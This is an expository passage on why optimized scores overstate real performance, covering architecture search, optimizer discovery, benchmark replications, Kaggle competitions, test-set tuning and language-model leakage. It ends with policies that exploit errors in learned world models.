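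Stopping when the validation error rises doesn't help here, because that error doesn't rise. Zela and colleagues found a different warning sign in the curvature of the validation loss, which is how sharply the loss bends upward as the α values change. They measured curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. Across 24 architectures in one search space, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.867 with test error.

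"Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search" proposes an early-stopping rule based on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the validation loss with respect to the architecture parameters. The rule averages this eigenvalue over five passes through the data, stops the search if the average has grown by more than a third since five passes earlier, and returns the design from that earlier pass. This lowered the average test error on all 12 combinations of search space and dataset, in one case from 4.66% to 3.05%. With three runs per combination, some of the smaller improvements could be chance.

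Curvature could matter because of step 4, which moves the α values from the point the search found, α*, to a nearby point α′ where each choice is all or nothing. *Efficient Architecture Search via Bi-level Data Pruning* (2023) sets out the argument with a Taylor expansion. The slope is zero at a minimum, so to a good approximation:

loss(α′) − loss(α*) ≈ ½ (α′ − α*)ᵀ H (α′ − α*)

If the largest eigenvalue of H, the matrix of second derivatives, is λ and the move has length d, the loss rises by at most about ½λd². Zela and colleagues checked this by converting search networks without retraining them, and found no large drop in accuracy when curvature was low.

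Zela and colleagues describe the failure as overfitting to the validation set, but some of their own results suggest it may be an effect of the conversion. The table shows averages over three CIFAR-10 runs per search space, with and without heavy random dropping of network paths during the search, a common way to discourage overfitting.

| Search space | Search network, validation accuracy: no dropping | Search network, validation accuracy: heavy dropping | Final network, test accuracy: no dropping | Final network, test accuracy: heavy dropping |
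|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations per link | 87.1% | 79.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| Convolution or skip | 88.4% | 79.9% | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Convolution, skip or nothing | 88.9% | 79.9% | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| Convolution or noise | 86.5% | 74.6% | 93.1% | 96.5% |

The final networks are 7 to 22 points more accurate than the search networks they came from. So the validation score did not overstate how good the final network would be, as it does when someone tunes a classifier. It ranked the designs wrongly. (Dropping paths also handicaps the search network directly, which explains at least part of the reversal.)

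Establishing overfitting in the strict sense would require scoring the search network itself on fresh images, but Zela and colleagues report test errors only for the retrained networks. Overfitting of this kind would be surprising in the 81-architecture space, because the search adjusts only 12 α values, which leaves little room to fit the quirks of the 25,000 validation images that DARTS normally uses on CIFAR-10.

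Conversion doesn't fully explain the failure either, because the final network gets new weights, and a jump in loss under the old weights may not persist after retraining. A more likely explanation is that an operation can be useful when blended with others in a small network with shared weights, but useless as the only operation at that point in a larger one. Most of the failure therefore seems to come from a mismatch between the network that DARTS scores and the network people use.

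Curvature is also an imperfect predictor of test accuracy. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) reports searches in which the eigenvalue kept growing and the final networks still matched or beat those from regularized methods. Two of Zela and colleagues' own runs ended with nearly the same eigenvalue (0.275 and 0.280) but test accuracies of 94.6% and 96.4%.

The recommended remedy is to run four searches with different amounts of regularization, train each resulting design briefly from scratch, and pick the one with the best validation score. The final choice then relies less on the score from the search itself, because it uses the score of something close to the real network.

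### Lion and the small proxy tasks

A wider version of this mismatch arises in searches over training algorithms, the rules that turn gradients into changes in a network's weights. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, wrote each candidate rule as a short program of common mathematical functions. They evolved a population of 1,000 programs with the aging method, starting from AdamW, the usual choice for large networks. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but scored only 20,000 to 30,000, because most of the others duplicated earlier ones.

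The search scored each program by the validation performance of a tiny network trained with it. Training took up to 20 minutes on one chip. For images, the network had three layers and was trained on a tenth of ImageNet at reduced resolution. The tasks the programs were ultimately meant for could be more than 10,000 times larger.

Chen and colleagues tested programs from the searches on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy to see whether progress on the proxy carried over. Performance on the larger task eventually began to fall while the proxy score kept rising. They call this "meta-overfitting", but Schneider and colleagues use that term for a different quantity, the score inflation they measure. The decline began about 15% of the way through one search and 90% of the way through another. It began early in half of their 50 searches, and the searches where it began later tended to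 find programs that worked better on the larger task.

Chen and colleagues do not separate sampling error from mismatch. That would require rescoring the leading programs on the same small task with fresh images and new random seeds. If the high scores held up, the programs would really be better at the small task, and the decline elsewhere would be due to mismatch.

Mismatch between the small proxy task and the larger task probably explains most of the decline on the larger task. Luck alone would usually only flatten that curve, because a program with a higher noisy score is still somewhat more likely to be a better program. When the small task had less data, the search was more likely to produce algorithms with stronger regularization, which a network trained on little data needs. The programs also contain constants that act as learning rates, and a constant that is ideal for a tiny network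 can easily be wrong for a large one. Noise probably contributed as well, since the turning point varied widely.

To address overfitting to the small proxy task used in its search, "Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" tested programs in stages. The most promising programs moved to a task 10 times larger than the proxy, and only those that beat the baseline there moved to one 100 times larger. The researchers then removed parts of the surviving program that made no difference, partly by hand, and named the resulting algorithm Lion.

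Lion worked well on many tasks very different from the proxy. With one standard image network, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 77.4%, and it gained 2.9 points on a separately collected ImageNet test set. In the same paper, two optimizers from an earlier automated search did worse than AdamW by 1.2 to 1.6 points. But on a very large body of text, Chen and colleagues saw no difference in next-word prediction between language models trained with Lion and those trained with a standard optimizer. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, still treats transfer from small tasks to full-scale training as an open question for each discovered algorithm.

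### Benchmarks that score every architecture

Several groups have trained every architecture in a small space and published the scores in a table. Anyone can then replay a search against the table and see how much test accuracy its choices lose. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) describes one such table, NAS-Bench-101, which covers 423,624 architectures on CIFAR-10 with three training runs for each.

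Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, trained and evaluated 15,625 architectures on three image datasets. Their CIFAR-10 results are unsuitable for measuring overfitting, because the test scores come from networks trained on twice as much data as the networks used for the validation scores. On the other two datasets, both scores come from the same trained network, so comparing them is fair.

One of those datasets is a reduced ImageNet with only 3,000 validation images, so the standard error of a score is up to 0.9 points. A search in *Learning to Rank Ace Neural Architectures via Normalized Discounted Cumulative Gain* (2021) nearly always found the architecture with the best validation score in the search space. On the test set, its choices ranked on average about 2nd out of every 1,000 architectures. The test set also had only 3,000 images, so a few of the architectures that ranked higher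 were probably lucky. Even a search that nearly always maximized the validation score therefore chose architectures that ranked very near the top on the test set.

*Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues, 2020) compares ways of searching for networks that balance accuracy against the computation they require, using 208,537 architectures scored on 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, a sophisticated evolutionary algorithm did best on the validation set. But on the test set, a simple local search that changes one part of a network at a time was ahead between about 100 and 18,000 evaluations. By 100,000 evaluations, the two methods did not differ significantly.

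The networks share one set of trained weights, so their scores may be a poor guide to how well each would do if trained alone. But sharing weights helps in measuring overfitting, because each network gets its validation and test scores with the same weights. The lead that the stronger search method lost on the test images must therefore have come from fitting the particular validation images. The stronger method did overfit more, but this mainly removed its advantage over the simpler method.

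Searches on these tables should show only mild overfitting, because all the networks are trained before the search begins and even the most adaptive search can only pick from a fixed list. For 208,537 networks and 10,000 images, the bound for fixed candidates limits the average inflation to 2.5 points whatever the search does, so the much worse adaptive rate can't appear in this kind of benchmark.

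Randomness in training also adds noise to the tables. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) tested whether an architecture's score in a new training run is better predicted by its recorded score from a single earlier run or by a statistical model fitted to the scores of many architectures. The model predicted better when it was fitted to more than about 21,500 architectures. A search can therefore reduce the effect of lucky runs by using the scores of similar architectures.

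Benchmarks that evaluate every architecture in a search space are a good answer to the concern that architecture search mostly fits noise in the validation set, but they don't address proxy mismatch, where the search optimizes something other than the performance of the final architecture. Zela and colleagues had a complete table of results for their space of 81 architectures, and DARTS still moved away from the best one because it was minimizing the loss of a network that blended the candidate operations, which was not in the table.

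### Language-model agents as architecture researchers

A language-model agent that writes its own code is not limited to a fixed list of candidates. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent an unusual image network to improve. Over about ten weeks, the agent ran roughly 100 experiments, one at a time, using about 2,400 GPU-hours. In each experiment, it proposed a change, wrote the code, trained the network and compared the result with the current best. It kept the change if the result was better and reversed it otherwise.

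Under this rule, each change gets only one experiment, so a lucky result can remain the best for a long time. Real and colleagues tried to remove this weakness from evolutionary search. The small number of experiments limits the damage a little.

In this run, one early idea produced about 80% of the improvement on CIFAR-10, and a long plateau followed. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's preference for small, safe changes to the keep-if-better rule rather than to the model. They also describe "cross-scale anti-transfer", in which decisions made on small problems carry over to larger ones where they no longer fit. The agent's final design performed well on the small benchmarks but trailed the best networks on ImageNet. This resembles the decline Chen and colleagues saw, although here the network, the dataset and the agent's instructions all changed between stages.

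There is little evidence on agents. This study covers one run of one agent on one problem, and it examines the agent's behaviour, not how much its scores were inflated. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) finds little adaptive overfitting over 200 queries, but it covers hyperparameters and pipelines, not architectures. To measure the effect in agents, researchers would have to repeat the same search many times and score every accepted change on images the agent never used, both at the small scale where the agent worked and at the larger scale where people want to use the result.

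## Evidence that reused benchmarks stay informative

Researchers have been scoring models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images since 2009. They could build on earlier ideas that had scored well, so the field as a whole has run one long adaptive search using the test set as a validation set. At the worst-case rate of √(k/n) for k queries on n images, a thousand queries could inflate a score by about 32 points, and researchers have surely made far more than a thousand. If anything close to the worst case applied, CIFAR-10 scores would fall sharply on new images.

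### New images for two old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could.

The CIFAR-10 images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures sorted by search keyword. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and took unused pictures from the most common keywords in nearly the same proportions as CIFAR-10. One researcher picked about 9,000 candidates using the original labelling instructions, and another removed the doubtful ones. After discarding near-duplicates, they kept about 2,000 images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

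Most ImageNet papers report accuracy on the 50,000-image validation set, because the organizers never released the labels of the official test set. Recht and colleagues therefore replicated the validation set. They collected 208,145 candidate pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied almost all of the originals. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 pictures, which mixed new pictures with originals, and selected those that showed a given object. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. For each of the 1,000 categories, Recht and colleagues chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies matched the spread among the originals.

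A model's drop in accuracy between the old test set and the new one is the sum of three gaps:

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

A is the model's accuracy on the whole population of images that the old test set represents, and B is the equivalent for the new test set. The adaptivity gap, old score − A, is the inflation that reuse can cause, including the selection effect and adaptive overfitting. The distribution gap, A − B, is positive if the new images are harder. The last gap, B − new score, is only sampling error, about one point either way, because nobody had tuned a model on the new images.

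Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the models with the highest old scores generally fell the least. Recht and colleagues summarized the results with two straight lines, in percentage points:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Leads between models grew on the new test sets. On CIFAR-10, a version of VGG, an older network design, fell from 93.0% on the old test set to 84.9% on the new images, while a newer network fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, so a lead of about 4 points became one of about 8. If researchers had been raising their scores by fitting the old test images, each point gained on the old set would have brought less than a point on the new one, and the slopes would be below 1. The rankings barely changed, with no model moving more than four places out of 34 on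 CIFAR-10 or five out of 67 on ImageNet.

A slope above 1 doesn't rule out a small amount of overfitting, because any harder test set will spread out models that were bunched together near 100%, which could mask the overfitting. One can check this with a simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration. It assigns each image a difficulty and each network a skill, and assumes that difficulty is normally distributed. For a network with accuracy a, z(a) is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction a of the area to its left. If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, every network's z should fall by the same amount.

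For the VGG network, z fell from 1.48 on the old images to 1.03 on the new ones, a drop of 0.44 before rounding. The best network scored 98.4% on the old images, a z of 2.14. Subtracting 0.44 gives 1.70, or an accuracy of 95.5%, which is what it scored on the new images. The match is partly luck, since a score on 2,000 images is uncertain by about a point, but there is no sign that the best network overfit the old test images more than a middling one did.

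The same calculation fits ImageNet a little less well. The accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% on the old test set to 44.0% on the new one. The same drop in z would take the best network from 82.9% to 73.7%, but it scored 72.2%. The 1.5-point gap could be overfitting that built up over about five years of research, or it could arise because the new images vary more in difficulty than the old ones. Even if overfitting explains the whole gap, it is small next to the 26 points gained on the old test set in that time.

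### Could reuse have inflated every score equally?

Recht and colleagues point out that their design would not detect overfitting from reuse if it had inflated every model's score by the same amount. The fitted line would be lower, but its slope and the ranking of the models would be unchanged.

Two of their follow-up experiments make a large constant inflation unlikely. In the first, they divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into five parts and tested on each part in turn, training on the other four parts and the old test images. If years of tuning had made the old test score several points too high, the networks should have done worse on images that had never served as the test set. They did about equally well. The VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts and 93.6% on the old test set, and two stronger networks scored slightly higher on all five parts than on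 the old test set. A similar experiment with one ImageNet network also found no meaningful difference.

The training images in these comparisons are not entirely fresh, because researchers also choose hyperparameters that make networks train quickly and fit those images well. But on CIFAR-10 the comparisons allow for perhaps half a point of constant inflation, while the VGG network lost 8 points on the new images.

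In the second experiment, Recht and colleagues retuned three hyperparameters of a VGG network directly on the new CIFAR-10 images. If the published settings had suited only the old test images, other settings should have done much better on the new ones. The best settings they found raised accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%, and some of that half point is probably luck from picking the highest score.

Most of the drop must therefore come from harder images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found why the new ImageNet images were harder even though their selection frequencies matched those of the original images, and reported this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*.

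Suppose that eight of ten workers select a picture. If it comes from the unfiltered Flickr pool, where most pictures are poor examples of their category, its true selection frequency is probably below 80%, and chance raised the measured figure. If it comes from ImageNet, whose makers had already removed the poor examples, its true frequency is more likely to be above 80%. Matching pictures on measured frequency therefore pairs a worse Flickr picture with a better ImageNet one. This bias is closely related to the optimizer's curse.

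Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case. If true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution on Flickr and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet, then matching with n workers per picture produces a mixture of the two:

share that resembles unfiltered Flickr = (α + β) / (n + α + β)

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, this share is 4/14, or 29%. It approaches zero only as the number of workers becomes very large.

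Engstrom and colleagues then showed each real picture to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, although the original measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead. Weighting the new pictures to match the remeasured frequencies cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because even 40 workers give a noisy measurement, the researchers also corrected for the remaining noise in two ways. One left a drop of 4.6 points and the other 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

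Engstrom and colleagues cannot tell how much of the remaining drop comes from overfitting and how much from other differences between the two sets of pictures. The swapped-image experiments suggest that overfitting is the smaller part. But one subtle bias in choosing the pictures moved accuracy by about 8 points, so a replication like this cannot reliably detect a point or two of overfitting.

Scores can also be inaccurate even when rankings are preserved. The best ImageNet network's accuracy was 82.9% on the original images but 72.2% on the new ones, and a 10.7-point error matters when a system has to meet a safety threshold.

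### Networks designed by automated search

Some of the networks Recht and colleagues tested came from automated architecture search. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, used a search to design a small building block, then stacked copies of it to make NASNet. Liu, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Neural Architecture Search*, found the block for PNASNet with a more efficient search that starts from simple blocks and extends the promising ones. If automated search overfits benchmarks more than people do, these networks should have lost more accuracy on the new pictures than networks designed by people.

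| Network | Designed by | Old ImageNet score | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, large | Search | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| NASNet, large | Search | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
| SENet-154 | People | 81.3% | 70.5% | 10.8 |
| PolyNet | People | 80.9% | 70.3% | 10.5 |
| ResNet-152 | People | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | People | 74.4% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| PNASNet, mobile | Search | 74.1% | 60.9% | 13.3 |
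| NASNet, mobile | Search | 74.1% | 61.6% | 12.5 |
| Inception v2 | People | 74.0% | 61.2% | 12.8 |

The large searched networks lost no more accuracy than comparable hand-designed ones. Their drops were about the same as those of SENet-154 and PolyNet. They lost less than ResNet-152, but that comparison is less fair because more accurate networks generally lost less. In the difficulty calculation, applying ResNet-152's fall in z to the two large searched networks predicts new scores of 72.8% and 72.3%, close to the 72.2% that both achieved.

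The searched models small enough for mobile phones fell by 12.5 to 13.3 points, slightly more than the 11.4 to 12.8 points for hand-designed networks of similar accuracy. The difference averages under a point and comes from only three searched models, two of them versions of the same NASNet design, so it is weak evidence of extra overfitting.

However, both searches ran on CIFAR-10 and never used ImageNet scores. Liu and colleagues scored their candidates on 5,000 images held out from the CIFAR-10 training set. Zoph and colleagues also used held-out CIFAR-10 images and, according to Liu and colleagues, trained and scored 20,000 networks. For ImageNet, the researchers reused only the design of the building block. They trained new weights from scratch and chose the number of blocks and the width of the network themselves. A block that scored well by chance on the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images could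 not have gained a higher ImageNet score from that luck.

The ImageNet drops therefore show that the searches found designs that work well on other images, but not how much the searches inflated the winning blocks' scores. The CIFAR-10 replication also includes a searched network, which fell 6.6 points, from 95.4% to 88.8%, while hand-designed networks with similar scores fell by 6.5 to 8.0 points. This is a closer test because the search used the same dataset, but the old score again comes from the official test set rather than the images that guided the search. A direct test would evaluate the highest-scoring candidates from a search on fresh CIFAR-10 images without changing their weights.

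### Public and private scores on Kaggle

A better design would split one pool of test cases at random, let people tune against one part and keep the other secret. The two parts would differ in difficulty only by chance. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, does this routinely. Competitors submit predictions for the whole test set without knowing which cases belong to which part. During the competition they see only their score on the public part, and their score on the private part decides the final ranking.

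In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues analysed 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 scored by accuracy. In all but one of these, the line relating public and private accuracy was close to y = x, so a gain in public accuracy nearly always came with a similar gain in private accuracy.

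Averaging over all submissions could hide overfitting among the highest-scoring ones, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% by public score. They show four of the most popular competitions in detail. In two, public and private scores still agreed closely. In the third, on recognizing spoken words, private scores were about a point higher than public ones, the opposite of what overfitting would cause. In the fourth, on predicting insurance purchases, public scores were about a point too high.

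A one-point gap is small in practice, but it is large compared with the noise in the insurance competition. The competition's public part had 59,657 cases and the best accuracies were around 55%, so the standard error of a public score was only 0.2 points. Competitors made 24,532 submissions, and if these had been equally good and independent, picking the best would have inflated the score by about 0.8 points. They were neither, so selection alone should have inflated it by less. The competitors therefore probably adapted to the public cases, unless the split was slightly uneven. A statistical test across submissions also suggests adaptation. In the four popular competitions, gaps larger than chance would predict were most common among the top 10% and least common among teams' first submissions, although the test exaggerates such patterns because it treats similar submissions as independent.

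Adaptive overfitting does happen on Kaggle, but Roelofs and colleagues estimate that it typically inflates the accuracy of top submissions by less than one point. The larger gaps came from a few competitions, most of which had an identifiable problem.

| Competition task | Public cases | Private cases | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding brain recordings | 1,745 | 2,313 | All the data came from seven people, and the split was not random |
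| Detecting surfaces from a robot's sensors | 852 | 853 | The split was not random |
| Telling text from non-text | 90 | 210 | Very few public cases |
| Judging the sentiment of reviews | 400 | 100 | Few cases |
| A beginners' competition in Korea | 209 | 209 | Few cases |

Roelofs and colleagues treat these as outliers, which is reasonable for describing a typical competition, but the exceptions are useful to anyone designing a scorer. The brain-recording competition had thousands of cases, but recordings from the same person resemble each other, so the effective number of independent cases was closer to seven. A scorer built from many variations on a few situations would have the same weakness, and its number of cases would make it seem more precise than it is.

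Kaggle competitors are also fairly weak searchers compared with a program that can send queries continuously. The 24,532 submissions in the insurance competition came from many separate teams, each of which saw feedback mainly on its own attempts. The low inflation could mean that large test sets are hard to overfit, or that no team was in a good position to overfit them.

### Tuning directly on the test set

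Fregonara and colleagues measured the harm from tuning in a controlled experiment. Besides the CIFAR-10 searches described earlier, they ran the same kind of 30-candidate random search on MNIST-1D, a small artificial image task, and on three language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They trained 36,000 models in total. They measured the gain as the test score of the winner picked by test accuracy minus that of the winner picked by validation accuracy.

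They call this gain adaptive overfitting, but under random search it is purely the selection effect, and on average it equals the inflation of the winning score. Each search split its held-back cases at random into two equal halves, the validation set and the test set, so winners picked on either half should be equally good on new data. The validation winner's test score is unbiased because the test cases played no part in picking it, so any amount by which the test winner beats that score on the test set is due to luck.

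The table averages the gains over the eight models tried on each task. The standard errors follow from the models' average accuracy and the number of test cases. The last column shows how much the models gained when Fregonara and colleagues trained them on the test cases themselves.

| Task | Test cases | Standard error of a score | Gain from tuning on the test set | Gain from training on the test set |
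|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.23 points | 0.12 points | 5 to 8 points |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 35 to 46 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14 to 20 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14 to 19 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 509 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 26 to 41 |

Tuning on the test set produced a statistically significant gain for all 40 combinations of model and task. But the gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs in 35 of the 40, including 20 of the 24 that Fregonara and colleagues present as their main results. They conclude that tuning on the test set does much less harm than textbooks suggest.

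That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the variation between runs is sampling error in the test score. On CIFAR-10, the variation was 0.21 to 0.29 points, depending on the model, and sampling error accounts for about 0.23. The score of the best of 30 settings was therefore inflated by less than about one standard error. If the 30 candidates were equally good and independent, the best score would be inflated by two standard errors. The measured inflation matches what we would expect from the best of only two to four such candidates, so most of the 30 settings added little to it, as in the Adult search. Agbaria's searches, also with 30 candidates each, gave similar inflation of about two-thirds of a standard error.

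The gain from tuning on the test set always favours the person who does it, so it doesn't average out over many comparisons as variation between runs does. On MRPC, the language model DeBERTa beat RoBERTa when both were tuned on the validation set (86.2% to 86.0%) and when both were tuned on the test set (87.2% to 87.1%). But a researcher who tuned only RoBERTa on the test set would report 87.1% for it and 86.2% for DeBERTa, and would name the wrong winner. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that such mixed comparisons are unfair. Their finding that rankings survive applies when everyone tunes in the same way, in which case at most one neighbouring pair of models swapped places on any task.

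They also rescored the CIFAR-10 winners on the new test set that Recht and colleagues built. The winners picked by validation accuracy averaged 86.16% there, and those picked by test accuracy averaged 86.12%. Tuning on the test set raised the reported score without making the chosen models noticeably better or worse, as one would expect if the two halves were equally useful for choosing models.

The main limitation, which Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge, is that the search was small and unintelligent. They repeated one MNIST-1D experiment with 100 settings instead of 30, and with the validation and test sets enlarged to 10,000 cases each. The two rules still picked the same winner in about half the searches. But more settings should increase the inflation and more cases should reduce it, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the extra settings.

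Across all the tasks, tuning on the test set inflated the score by less than a tenth as much as training on it did. The score could have been inflated much further, but random search had no way to do so. Whether another search method can inflate it more depends on how much the method can learn from its scores and how different its candidates can be.

### Leaked answers and selective reporting in language models

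Benchmark scores for language models can be too high for reasons other than adaptive overfitting. A model may have trained on the test questions and answers because they were in the text its developer collected. Or a developer may test several versions in private and submit only the best one to a public leaderboard. These problems grow in different ways and need different remedies, though headlines about "overfitted benchmarks" tend to merge them.

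Leaked answers can inflate the score of a model that nobody has tuned on the benchmark. Fregonara and colleagues raised language models' accuracy by 14 to 41 points by training them on the GLUE test cases, an extreme form of leakage. Picking the best of 30 settings by test score raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and task. Real leaks are usually less complete, since a question may appear only once in a vast amount of training text, but even a partial leak could easily raise scores more than ordinary tuning does.

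Selective reporting produces the selection effect even without adaptation. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, each right 80% of the time, and tests them on 500 questions. The standard error of each score is 1.8 points, so if the scores are independent, the highest-scoring version should score about 2.8 points above its true accuracy. Reporting all ten scores, or retesting the chosen version on new questions, would remove the advantage.

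This happens in ordinary research as well. GLUE's organizers withhold the test labels, and many researchers therefore report accuracy on the development set, which they also use for tuning. Fregonara and colleagues trace the practice through published papers and code. For some of the smaller tasks, the developers of BERT, an influential early language model, trained it several times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on the development set. RoBERTa's published code saved the version with the highest validation accuracy and reported its score on the same data. The measurements above suggest that such choices add a point or two to reported accuracy on small tasks like RTE.

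The methods that detect overfitting on image benchmarks would not always detect leaked test questions. If every question in a Kaggle-style test set had leaked, the public and private scores would be inflated equally, so comparing them would show no gap. Accuracy would fall on newly written questions, but it could also fall because those questions were harder, as happened with the new ImageNet pictures. To separate these causes, a benchmark's makers would have to write all the questions at once, divide them at random, and keep one part from both developers and the public for several years. Recht and colleagues recommend such a hidden reserve for future datasets. A model trained after the public part was released could then score higher on that part because of leakage, selective reporting or adaptation. Testing a model trained before the release, only once, would show whether the two parts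 were equally hard.

The GLUE experiments are the best controlled evidence here on language models, but the models had only 12 to 142 million parameters, and the tasks had fixed answers. The experiments support the view that limited tuning on a test set does only modest harm. They are much weaker evidence about a current model whose developer has run thousands of training experiments while tracking scores on the same few leaderboards.

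## What happens when an optimizer works against a learned model

In the tuning and benchmark studies, scores were wrong mainly because of sampling error. A learned model also has systematic error. If it has learned something false, it repeats the mistake on every query. A third view is that neither group of studies is a good guide to optimizing against a learned model, because the optimizer can steer its candidates towards the model's mistakes. The Lion search had a version of this problem when its programs kept improving on small proxy tasks while getting worse on larger ones.

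### How a search ends up in a model's errors

The candidates here are policies, which are rules for choosing an agent's next action. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, explain how training a policy inside a learned model goes wrong:

1. An existing policy, often a random one, acts in the real environment and records what happens. The data cover the situations this policy gets into.
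2. A neural network learns from these data to predict the next situation from the current one and the chosen action. It is accurate where it has seen many examples. Elsewhere it extrapolates, and some of its predictions are too favourable.
3. The optimizer tries changes to the policy inside the model and keeps those that raise the predicted reward. Real improvements raise it, but so do changes that lead into situations where the model is too favourable.
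4. The optimizer builds on those changes, which takes the policy further from the original data, to where nobody has checked the model.

Testing the model on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem, because that data also comes from the old policy. Trying the new policy from fresh starting positions helps only a little, since the same model predicts the results and tends to make the same mistakes.

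The best of a million equally good, independent candidates scores only about 4.9 standard errors too high on a validation set. When an optimizer works against a learned model instead, the score can be too high by as much as the largest model error the optimizer can reach, and the model's typical error is a poor guide to that maximum.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this into a theorem. It defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. For problems with finitely many situations and actions, it proves that when policies can vary continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The two policies might differ by only a trivial amount, so a model can be exploitable in this sense without it mattering much.

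A second result limits the damage. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let H be the planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, over all situations and actions. The model and reality cannot then rank two policies in opposite orders by margins of more than ε each, provided that

H < √(ε/δ)

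If δ is 0.001 and the horizon is 10 steps, the margin is at most 0.1, or 1% of the highest possible reward. With a horizon of 100 steps, it can reach 10, or 10% of the highest possible reward. Long plans are therefore much harder to check than short ones. But δ is the worst error anywhere, while a test on held-back data estimates the average error in familiar situations.

### Agents trained inside a learned game

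Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave an early demonstration with a video game in which the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent dies. An evolutionary search then tuned the 1,088 parameters of the agent's controller, scoring each version by how long it survived inside the network's model of the game.

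In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from ever firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which probably made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model less predictable using temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its predictions. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested each one over 100 games in the real environment.

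| Temperature | Average survival in the model | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play, for comparison | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents survived almost to the time limit inside the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Ranking the temperatures by score in the model nearly reverses their order in the real game, so finding the best setting required testing in the real game.

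The low-temperature results are weaker evidence of steering than they seem. At a temperature of 0.1, the model's monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so almost any policy would have scored nearly perfectly and the optimizer did not have to find an error. The early experiments, where particular movements stopped the fireballs, are better examples of a search finding a model's mistakes.

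Kurutach and colleagues trained policies to make simulated bodies swim, hop or run, treating a physics simulator as the real environment. Their method repeatedly collected a few thousand time steps of experience, refitted a neural network model of the environment to all the data so far, and optimized the policy in that model. When they used a single network on the swimming task, the predicted reward rose during each round of optimization, but the actual reward was falling by the end of the round.

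### Robot policies in learned video models

Newer world models generate video of what a robot's cameras would show after each action. Researchers can use them to estimate how well existing policies would do without running every one on a real robot. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that such a model preserved the ranking of different policies, although it struggled to show realistic contact with objects.

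Later models' predictions have come closer to real success rates. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success, based on 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones for each policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 for six policies, each compared over 90 sessions.

These results are impressive, but nobody had optimized the policies against the model. In the second study, the model received only the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, so the policy could not react to the model's predictions. This tests the model at step 2 of the mechanism, before optimization begins.

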